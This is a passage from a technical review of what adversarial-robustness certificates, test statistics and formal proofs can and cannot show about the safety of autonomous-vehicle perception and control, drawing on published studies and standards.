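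*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys attacks that researchers have demonstrated. A printed patch on the bonnet of a car hid the car from a widely used object detector. Patterns that looked like dirt on the road made a lane-centring system steer left. Some attacks need no printing. In one, a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80 km/h. In another, flickering LEDs put stripes into the camera's image that people at the scene could not see. Reflective patches can also have no effect by day and mislead the network only when headlights shine on them at night.

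A proof against patches would have to cover a different set of perturbations, in which the pixels under the patch can take any value and the rest stay fixed. The verifier would also have to consider every position of the patch. A patch 5 pixels wide has 784 possible positions in a 32×32 image, and a patch 50 pixels wide has almost two million in a 1920×1080 frame. As the car approaches the patch, its size and angle in the image change, so a proof for one frame would not cover the next.

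### From single images to detectors and video

A detector has to find objects as well as name them, so it returns a variable-length list of labelled boxes instead of a single label. It can miss a pedestrian, report one who isn't there, or put the box in the wrong place. Many detectors also compare overlapping boxes and delete all but the most confident. A detector therefore has no single margin to divide by a slope, so anyone who wants a certificate must first decide which of these errors it should rule out.

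Other driving networks return quantities such as the distance to the car in front. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the distance estimator in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system used on public roads, and a YOLOv8 detector that detected only stop signs. The attacks, all applied digitally to recorded images, included FGSM, the single-step version of the I-FGSM attack in the CLEVER experiments, and Auto-PGD, a stronger attack with many steps.

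| Attack | Average distance error, cars within 20 m | Stop signs found |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.30 m | 63% |
| FGSM | 18.34 m | 61% |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 m | 89% |

A robustness result for distance estimation would be a poor guide to stop-sign detection, and vice versa. Auto-PGD caused the largest errors in the distance estimates but did the least harm to stop-sign detection. Under random noise, the distance estimates hardly changed, but the detector missed more than a third of the signs.

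A defence can also improve one output and worsen another. Randomly resizing or padding the noisy images, or adding more noise, raised the share of stop signs found from 63% to 75%, but changed the average distance error for cars 60 to 80 m away from 0.14 m to −24 m. A car needs both outputs, so the developer has to test a defence on both before choosing it.

A camera that records 30 frames a second would need 1,800 certificates a minute, one for each frame. Requiring all of them may be too strict, because a tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, can often compensate for an error in a single frame. But a patch stays in view, so it can cause errors in many consecutive frames. One of the attacks that Chen and colleagues tested adjusts its patch in every frame as the car ahead moves. A steering error also changes the position of the camera, so the next image may lie outside the set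 that the verifier checked.

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues studied a network that parks a simulated car. Its input combines five successive lidar scans, which measure distances with laser beams over one second. The verifier Marabou confirmed that the network would not choose certain dangerous movements in three situations, but each check covered only the exact recorded input. Bellotti and colleagues tested noisy inputs with 1,000 random trials per setting. In one situation with moderate noise, the network chose the dangerous movement in 11% of trials. They leave the verification of whole ranges of inputs to future work.

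The size of the change that first causes an error does not show how serious the error is. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested a driving model with 10 billion parameters that plans a path and writes a short explanation of it. They added noise, fog and changes in brightness to 1,996 real video clips, and called a noise level safe if the average path error rose by less than 15%. By this measure, the model tolerated stronger noise at stop signals (a standard deviation of 70, the highest they tested) than when keeping its lane (50). But when a perturbation changed the explanation, the path also changed by a very large amount in 11.8% of cases at stop signals, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping.

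The two noise thresholds are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 50 to 70 for stop signals and 10 to 70 for lane keeping. The difference in severity still matters when robustness is summarised as a distance, because two situations with the same safe distance could have very different consequences once a change exceeds it.

Some errors will also have no effect because another part of the vehicle corrects them. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, 2020) gives guidance on building autonomous vehicles with several different layers of protection. A bound on one network cannot show whether such layers would correct that network's errors.

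### A different road

Fog, patches and noise alter images from the test set, but a car that moves to another country meets scenes that do not resemble the test set at all. De Candido (2023), in *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, measured the effect of such a move with two public sets of vehicle movements, highD from German motorways and NGSIM from US highways. A network used three seconds of speeds, accelerations and distances to surrounding vehicles, not camera images, to predict whether a vehicle would change lanes, in which direction and how soon.

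De Candido removed the obvious differences by converting the units, matching the sampling rates and balancing the number of lane changes, then trained ten types of network on the German data. Almost all were more than 95% accurate on German test data, but none exceeded 35% on the US data, where picking one of the five possible answers at random would give 20%. He gives the average drop as 72%, although the abstract says "up to 70%". Networks trained on the US data lost only 25% when tested on the German data, but they were less accurate to begin with, perhaps because the US training set was much smaller.

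Traffic was faster in the German dataset, and vehicles were closer together in the US dataset. A separate network identified which dataset a recording came from with 97% accuracy. De Candido computed no robustness bounds, but certificates around the German test inputs would have given little warning of the drop, because each would cover small changes to one German recording, while the US recordings differ in speed, spacing and acceleration all at once.

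Part of the difference is in what the inputs mean. De Candido found that the patterns of speed and distance before a left lane change differed between the two countries. When the same movements call for a different prediction, a network that keeps its old prediction is stable but wrong, and no certified distance can be used to detect the error. Retraining on the new data helps, but the networks that De Candido retrained in the ordinary way became much less accurate on the German data they were first trained on.

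## What robustness results can support in a safety case

A classifier can have a large certified radius around an image it misclassifies. For example, a car's classifier might read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a 30 km/h sign, and a verifier might certify that label at an L2 radius of 0.5. The certificate is valid, but it proves only that every image within that radius gets the same wrong label. Camera noise within that radius would not correct the label, so the car could misread the sign in frame after frame as it approaches.

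### From a score to a safety claim

To argue from a robustness score to a claim such as "the car stops at stop signs", a developer has to support five separate claims. One concerns the operational design domain, the range of roads, weather, traffic and other conditions that the driving system has to handle.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Does CLEVER supply it? | Does a certificate supply it? |
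|---|---|---|---|
| The score is a true lower bound | A proof that covers the program as it runs in the car | No | Yes, if the proof allows for rounding |
| The label is correct | Comparison with reliable human labels | No | No |
| The tested images represent the operational design domain | Records of how people collected the images, compared with data on where and when the cars will drive | No | No |
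| The perturbations include the real hazards | Measurements of noise, weather and wear, and a study of possible attacks | No | Only for hazards that fit inside the certified ball |
| The argument accounts for what each error does to the vehicle | Hazard analysis and tests of the whole vehicle | No | No |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and whose predictions are certified not to change within a given perturbation radius. Checking that the predictions are correct requires human labels, which a car does not have on the road. If the car computed a certificate for every frame, it could get a valid one for a misread stop sign, and nothing in that certificate would distinguish it from one for a sign the car had read correctly.

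A certificate can help with the fourth claim when the hazard is small and well understood. If measurements show that electronic noise in the camera never changes a pixel value by more than one brightness level, an L-infinity certificate at 1/255 proves that this noise cannot change the classifier's label for the tested image. The certificate doesn't cover the sticker.

Errors also differ in their consequences. Reading "stop" as "30 km/h" could send the car into crossing traffic, while reading "30 km/h" as "stop" could make it brake suddenly in front of another vehicle. A targeted certificate can rule out one specific change of label, but engineers need a hazard analysis to determine which changes are dangerous.

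### How much a clean test can show

The third claim depends partly on statistics. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 10,000 images, drawn independently from the conditions in which the car will drive, and the classifier makes no errors. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000.

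A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If the classifier must read a sign in every frame, a failure rate of 0.0003 means about 32 errors an hour. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one error an hour would take about 324,000 independent test images without a failure. Real classifiers also make errors in testing. The better of the two sign classifiers that Berghoff and colleagues studied misclassified 1% of its test images, which would be 1,080 errors an hour at the same frame rate.

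Stricter targets soon become impossible to verify by testing alone. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a threshold of 10^−9 failures per flight hour for aircraft. Verifying that rate at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

Certificates do not reduce the number of test images needed. If all 10,000 test images were correctly labelled and certified, the same calculation would show that up to 3 in 10,000 future images might be misclassified or uncertified. This is stronger evidence than a clean accuracy test because each success covers every input in a ball around the image. But there are still only 10,000 independent observations, and a new stop sign may look different from all the tested images.

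Consecutive video frames weaken the calculation much more. At 30 frames a second, 10,000 frames last less than six minutes and show only about 111 signs if each sign stays in view for three seconds. In the extreme case, the classifier reads each sign correctly in all 90 frames or wrongly in all of them. The test then contains about 111 independent observations, and the 95% limit on the share of misread signs is 2.7%, about 90 times the limit for independent frames.

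In most cases, frames of the same sign are partly correlated. Statisticians often approximate the effective sample size as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per sign and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same sign. A correlation of only 0.1 reduces the effective sample size of 10,000 frames to about 1,000 and raises the limit to roughly 0.3%.

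Correlation between errors also changes their effect. A tracker may correct all 32 errors if they are spread over an hour, but 32 in succession last about a second, which may be long enough for the car to miss a stop sign. A safety case should therefore count signs or encounters as well as frames.

### Asking what each piece of evidence contributes

One way to connect test results to a safety claim is to start with a contract for the network, as Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) do in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*. The contract lists assumptions about the surroundings and guarantees about the output. For a sign classifier, it might assume that a stop sign is within 40 metres and at least 80% visible, and guarantee the label "stop". Whenever the assumptions hold, the guarantee must hold with at least a stated probability.

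A test or robustness analysis measures something else, such as the share of images certified at a radius of 2/255. To use this figure as evidence, the developer has to argue that a high enough value implies the required probability in the contract. Burton and colleagues mark the places in a safety case where such an argument is necessary, and propose four questions about the evidence. They apply the questions to ordinary test sets and to a verification method from 2017 that searches the region around an image for label changes:

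| Question | Ordinary test set | Robustness verification |
|---|---|---|
| Can it reveal the relevant faults? | It measures overall performance but may miss systematic weaknesses, and it is poor at finding robustness problems | It looks for label changes under the chosen perturbations |
| Does the measurement relate to the required performance? | Yes, if the test and the road have similar conditions | The relationship is unclear |
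| Is the sample representative? | It may share the biases of the training data and lack rare cases | The analysis covers a whole region, but only around chosen images |
| Can the result be extended to all inputs? | Only as far as the size and variety of the data allow | No clear method exists |

A certificate does badly on the second question in the case of the misread stop sign. The classifier gives the same wrong label throughout the region, so the analysis finds no fault even though the contract fails at every point. Burton and colleagues conclude that existing performance measures are of limited value on their own and that a convincing argument will need to combine several. Their questions help a reviewer find gaps, but they don't set a standard for how much evidence would be enough to close them.

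### Checking whether the conclusion follows

A safety claim may not follow from the evidence even when each piece of evidence is good. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, show this with a detector that draws boxes around pedestrians. They call a detection safe if the predicted box contains the whole box drawn by a human labeller. The usual accuracy measure, which is the area shared by the two boxes divided by their combined area, can give an unsafe detection a higher score than a safe one. A box that leaves out part of a pedestrian may score above 0.5, while a much larger box that contains the whole pedestrian scores below it. A car that stays out of the predicted box is sure to avoid the pedestrian only in the second case.

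To correct boxes that are too small, Cheng and colleagues add a step that enlarges every prediction. They find the greatest enlargement that any training image needs, which in their example is 1.9 times the width and 1.2 times the height. Their safety argument at first has two premises:

- The training data faithfully represent the operational design domain.
- On the training data, every enlarged box covers the human label.

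The argument is meant to show that the enlarged boxes will cover pedestrians on the road. An attempt to prove it in formal logic with PVS, a program for checking proofs, failed because the premises did not include the claim that the human label covered the actual pedestrian. The proof succeeded once this claim was added, along with the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

The missing premise also affects arguments that assign a degree of confidence to each claim. Some methods would combine 100% confidence in the two original premises into 100% confidence in the conclusion, which could still be false if a label left out part of a pedestrian. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the combined figure as an upper bound on confidence unless a logical proof connects the premises to the conclusion.

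The same exercise exposes the gap between a certificate and a claim about stop signs. The conclusion that a classifier will read every sign correctly would follow from these four premises:

1. No perturbation shorter than r changes the label of any test image.
2. The classifier's label for every test image matches the human label.
3. Every human label names the sign that is really there.
4. Every image that the car will record lies within r of a test image that shows the same sign.

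A verifier can prove the first premise, a simple comparison establishes the second, and careful labelling supports the third. The fourth premise is false for any practical test set. For example, a second photograph of the same sign, taken after the sun comes out, may lie outside an L2 ball of radius 0.5 around the original photograph.

Cheng and colleagues make a similar assumption in their first premise, that any relationship found throughout the training data also holds throughout the operational design domain. They call this assumption extremely strong and use it to keep the example simple. A formal derivation shows which premises an argument needs, but someone still has to check whether they are true.

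### Weighting local robustness by actual use

A probability can replace the impossible requirement that test images lie close to every future image. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the probability that a classifier will misread the next input it meets. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

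λ = Σ Op_i × λ_i,

where Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the probability that the classifier misreads an input from that cell. The probabilities Op_i make up the operational profile, which describes how people will actually use the system.

A simplified example shows the effect of the weights. Suppose 90% of the stop signs that a car meets are in ordinary daylight, where the classifier misreads 0.01% of them, and 10% are in low sun, where it misreads 2%. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.21%. In a region where 30% of signs are in low sun, the same classifier has a failure rate of about 0.61%, almost three times as high, although no certificate would change.

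Unlike a list of safe distances, this approach produces the quantity that a safety case needs, with an estimate of its uncertainty. It weights weak spots by how often the system will encounter them. It also compares the classifier's answer with the true label, so it counts errors even where the wrong answer is stable. Engineers can apply the method to any trained classifier and replace the estimators for λ_i and Op_i as better ones appear. Self-driving cars are a promising application because developers already have millions of miles of road data from which to estimate the operational profile.

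The estimate can then be used in a fault tree, a diagram that shows how component failures combine to cause an accident. Suppose a car runs a stop sign only if its classifier misreads the sign and the sign is missing from its map. If the probabilities of these failures are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the failures are independent, both occur for 1 sign in 100,000. But a temporary sign at roadworks may be both hard to read and missing from the map. If every misread sign were also missing from the map, the map would prevent none of the failures and the rate would remain 1 in 1,000.

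Dong and colleagues built such a tree for an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and other equipment. A misclassification gives the robot's path planner wrong information, which may bring the robot too close to the equipment. Possible safeguards include acoustic guidance and keeping a greater distance when the classifier is uncertain. A local robustness bound could not show whether these safeguards work.

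The calculation rests on seven assumptions:

1. Images of different true classes are separated by some minimum distance, which engineers can estimate from existing data.
2. The data used to estimate the operational profile represent actual use.
3. All the images in a sufficiently small cell have the same true label.
4. In every cell, the classifier does better than random guessing.
5. Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
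6. The estimates of λ_i and Op_i are independent of one another.
7. For images, where testing every cell is impossible, choosing a sample of cells is the main source of uncertainty.

The misread stop sign could violate the fourth assumption. If a cell contains no labelled image, Dong and colleagues take the classifier's most common prediction there as the true label. If such a cell contained stop signs that the classifier consistently classified as 30 km/h signs, the recorded failure rate would be zero. They acknowledge that their assumption is strong if such cells exist, and suggest paying people to label more images.

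The fifth assumption matters because most images in a small pixel cell differ from its centre by something like random noise. Lighting changes alter pixels in a more coordinated way and may cause more errors, as they did for Berghoff and colleagues' sign classifiers. An attacker who places a sticker on a sign also chooses it deliberately. An average over likely inputs therefore cannot replace a separate study of deliberate attacks.

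The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so for the underwater robot, Dong and colleagues compressed 256×256 colour images to eight numbers and estimated the operational profile from them. They then tested a sample of small regions around images reconstructed from the compressed data. The result depends on how well eight numbers describe the relevant differences between images, and it may miss conditions absent from the data.

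Dong and colleagues' experiment with points in a square avoids this problem because each input has only two values. They tested all 62,500 cells. The ordinary test error was 1.8%, the unweighted average over cells was 0.30% and the weighted estimate was 0.49%. The weighted figure was higher than the unweighted one because inputs were most common near the boundary between classes, where the classifier made most of its errors.

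The published upper confidence bound is also 0.49%, but this figure may be wrong. It equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the number listed as the variance, whereas the paper's formula uses the square root of the variance. If the listed variance is correct, the bound should be about 0.88%. The two other experiments with points in a square show the same discrepancy.

Dong and colleagues measure λ_i by sampling rather than with CLEVER scores. They suggest that a certificate could also give a conservative estimate, based on the share of the cell it covers. This would rarely help with images, because in thousands of dimensions a certificate for 90% of a cell's radius covers almost none of its volume. Counting the rest of the cell as errors would give a failure rate of almost 100%, so in practice the certificate would have to cover the whole cell.

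### What standards and law ask for

None of the main standards for AI in vehicles treats a particular robustness score as proof of safety. The most specific is ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, first published in December 2024. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard, and it applies to safety-related AI systems in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO says the document describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It focuses on machine learning but does not cover deep neural networks in detail.

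ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, for example when a camera fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual pose. ISO issued a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such failures and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from conditions they have not discovered. Cheng and colleagues noted that the 2019 version gave only a high-level method and left companies to decide what evidence to produce. A certificate could be part of that evidence for small perturbations, but it would not cover the undiscovered conditions, because no one has thought to include them in the perturbation set.

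The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to choose and use formal methods to prove robustness properties. Verifiers produce such proofs, whereas CLEVER only estimates robustness. Developers can use the series to carry out an assessment, but they still have to decide which perturbations and what radius matter for their product.

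Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and their developers must address adversarial examples where appropriate. The article does not set a perturbation norm or a minimum radius. It also does not apply directly to cars that need EU type approval, the official authorisation to sell a vehicle model. For those, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes vehicle rules about AI safety components.

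### Proving something about the drive

A proof can also be about how the car moves instead of whether a label stays the same. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a controller would avoid collisions on a straight, single-lane road for a trip of any length. The mathematical model contains the controlled car and one other car, either ahead or behind, which may accelerate or brake at any time within its physical limits.

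When the other car is ahead, the proof compares where the two cars would come to rest if both braked. Suppose both travel at 30 metres a second. The car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s², but the one behind is guaranteed to brake at only 5 m/s². The car ahead could then stop in 56.25 metres, while the one behind might need 90, so the gap must exceed 33.75 metres. If the controller may wait a second at constant speed before braking, the gap must exceed 63.75 metres. At each step, the controller may choose any acceleration that satisfies this kind of condition. If its choice does not, a fallback rule makes it brake.

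The proof covers controllers that obey these conditions, but neither of the two neural networks that Prebet and colleagues trained always obeyed them. For the first network, a verifier found 14,917 regions of the input space that contained unsafe choices. When the car ahead braked hard, this network crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated runs, although a crash was avoidable at the start of every run. When a monitor checked every action and replaced the unsafe ones, there were no crashes. A version that chose the network's next-best safe action also had none.

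Prebet and colleagues then trained a second network with more examples of hard braking, and it completed 1,000 simulated runs without a crash. By the earlier calculation, the crash rate from similar starting conditions could still be as high as 0.3%. The verifier searched for failures instead of drawing random cases, and found 11,059 regions with unsafe choices. Simulations that began in those regions produced 8,713 crashes with hard braking. A few were artefacts of the simulator's time steps, but almost all the crashes that the network caused remained with smaller steps.

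A proof about driving depends on its model of the car and the road. In the simulator Prebet and colleagues used, the "brake" action originally only lowered the target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 metres a second with a target of 20 would speed up to 15. They had to change the settings before their conditions applied. The controller also receives the positions and speeds of the cars as numbers. A proof that it reacts safely to those numbers does not show that a camera can measure them correctly, or that a classifier can recognise a stop sign.

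*Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) checks the program that runs in the car as well as the network. The method first calculates a set of safe states, such as combinations of speed and distance, from which some action can always keep the car within the set. If the controller chooses such an action at every state in the set, the car stays safe at every later step, so the verifier has to check only one step ahead. Cruise control and lane keeping have separate safe sets, but their proofs depend on each other because a car cannot stay in its lane on a bend at every speed. The method can verify a controller or find a fault within minutes, provided that the models and assumptions are correct.

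He and his colleagues doubt that anyone can prove complete safety for a car that has to handle many cities, kinds of weather and other road users. They propose proving instead that the probability of failure is below a fixed threshold. This would better suit the statistical nature of perception, but the proof would still need an accurate operational profile, which describes how often each situation occurs. If the profile is wrong, the true probability of failure could be above the threshold.

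### Where robustness results are useful

Developers can use local robustness results for narrower purposes, such as comparing versions of a network, without first establishing the whole chain of claims. If an update reduces certified accuracy on a fixed set of stop-sign images, the developer can examine the images that lost their certificates before releasing the update. Both versions must be tested on the same images with the same norm, radius and time limits, and for CLEVER the same sampling settings. Because CLEVER's errors differ between networks, the developer should also check any change in CLEVER scores with attacks or a verifier.

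The comparison should also include ordinary accuracy. Dong and colleagues trained a network to detect five kinds of traffic sign for a small wheeled robot, then trained another version on adversarial examples. The second version was more robust, but its mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, was about 0.81, compared with 0.98 for the first. Their reliability estimates suggest that this loss could outweigh the gain in robustness, so a developer who looked only at robustness might have chosen the less reliable version.

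Within one network, low CLEVER scores can help identify images that deserve closer attention. The developer might find that many of them show faded signs or signs in low sun, and collect more images like these. The images can come from unlabelled video, since CLEVER needs only the network's outputs and gradients. But a misread stop sign may have a high score if small changes to the image don't change the wrong prediction, so people should also check a random sample of the high-scoring images.

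Robustness tests are most decisive when they refute a claim. A single valid counterexample disproves a safety case's claim that no change of up to two brightness levels can alter the label of a particular image. A low CLEVER score is only a reason to run an attack, which may find such a counterexample.

Counter-evidence can also expose a weakness in the tests. Burton and colleagues examined a network trained to detect pedestrians and found internal features that responded mainly to the lower half of the body. In 383 test images, ten such features were active for 80 to 85% of pedestrians, but for only 5 to 25% when the researchers covered the lower half. This gives the developer a reason to test the network on many more pedestrians behind parked cars and pushchairs before relying on its overall accuracy. It does not prove that the network will miss people whose legs are hidden, and in one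 published example the network still detected a woman whose lower body was covered.
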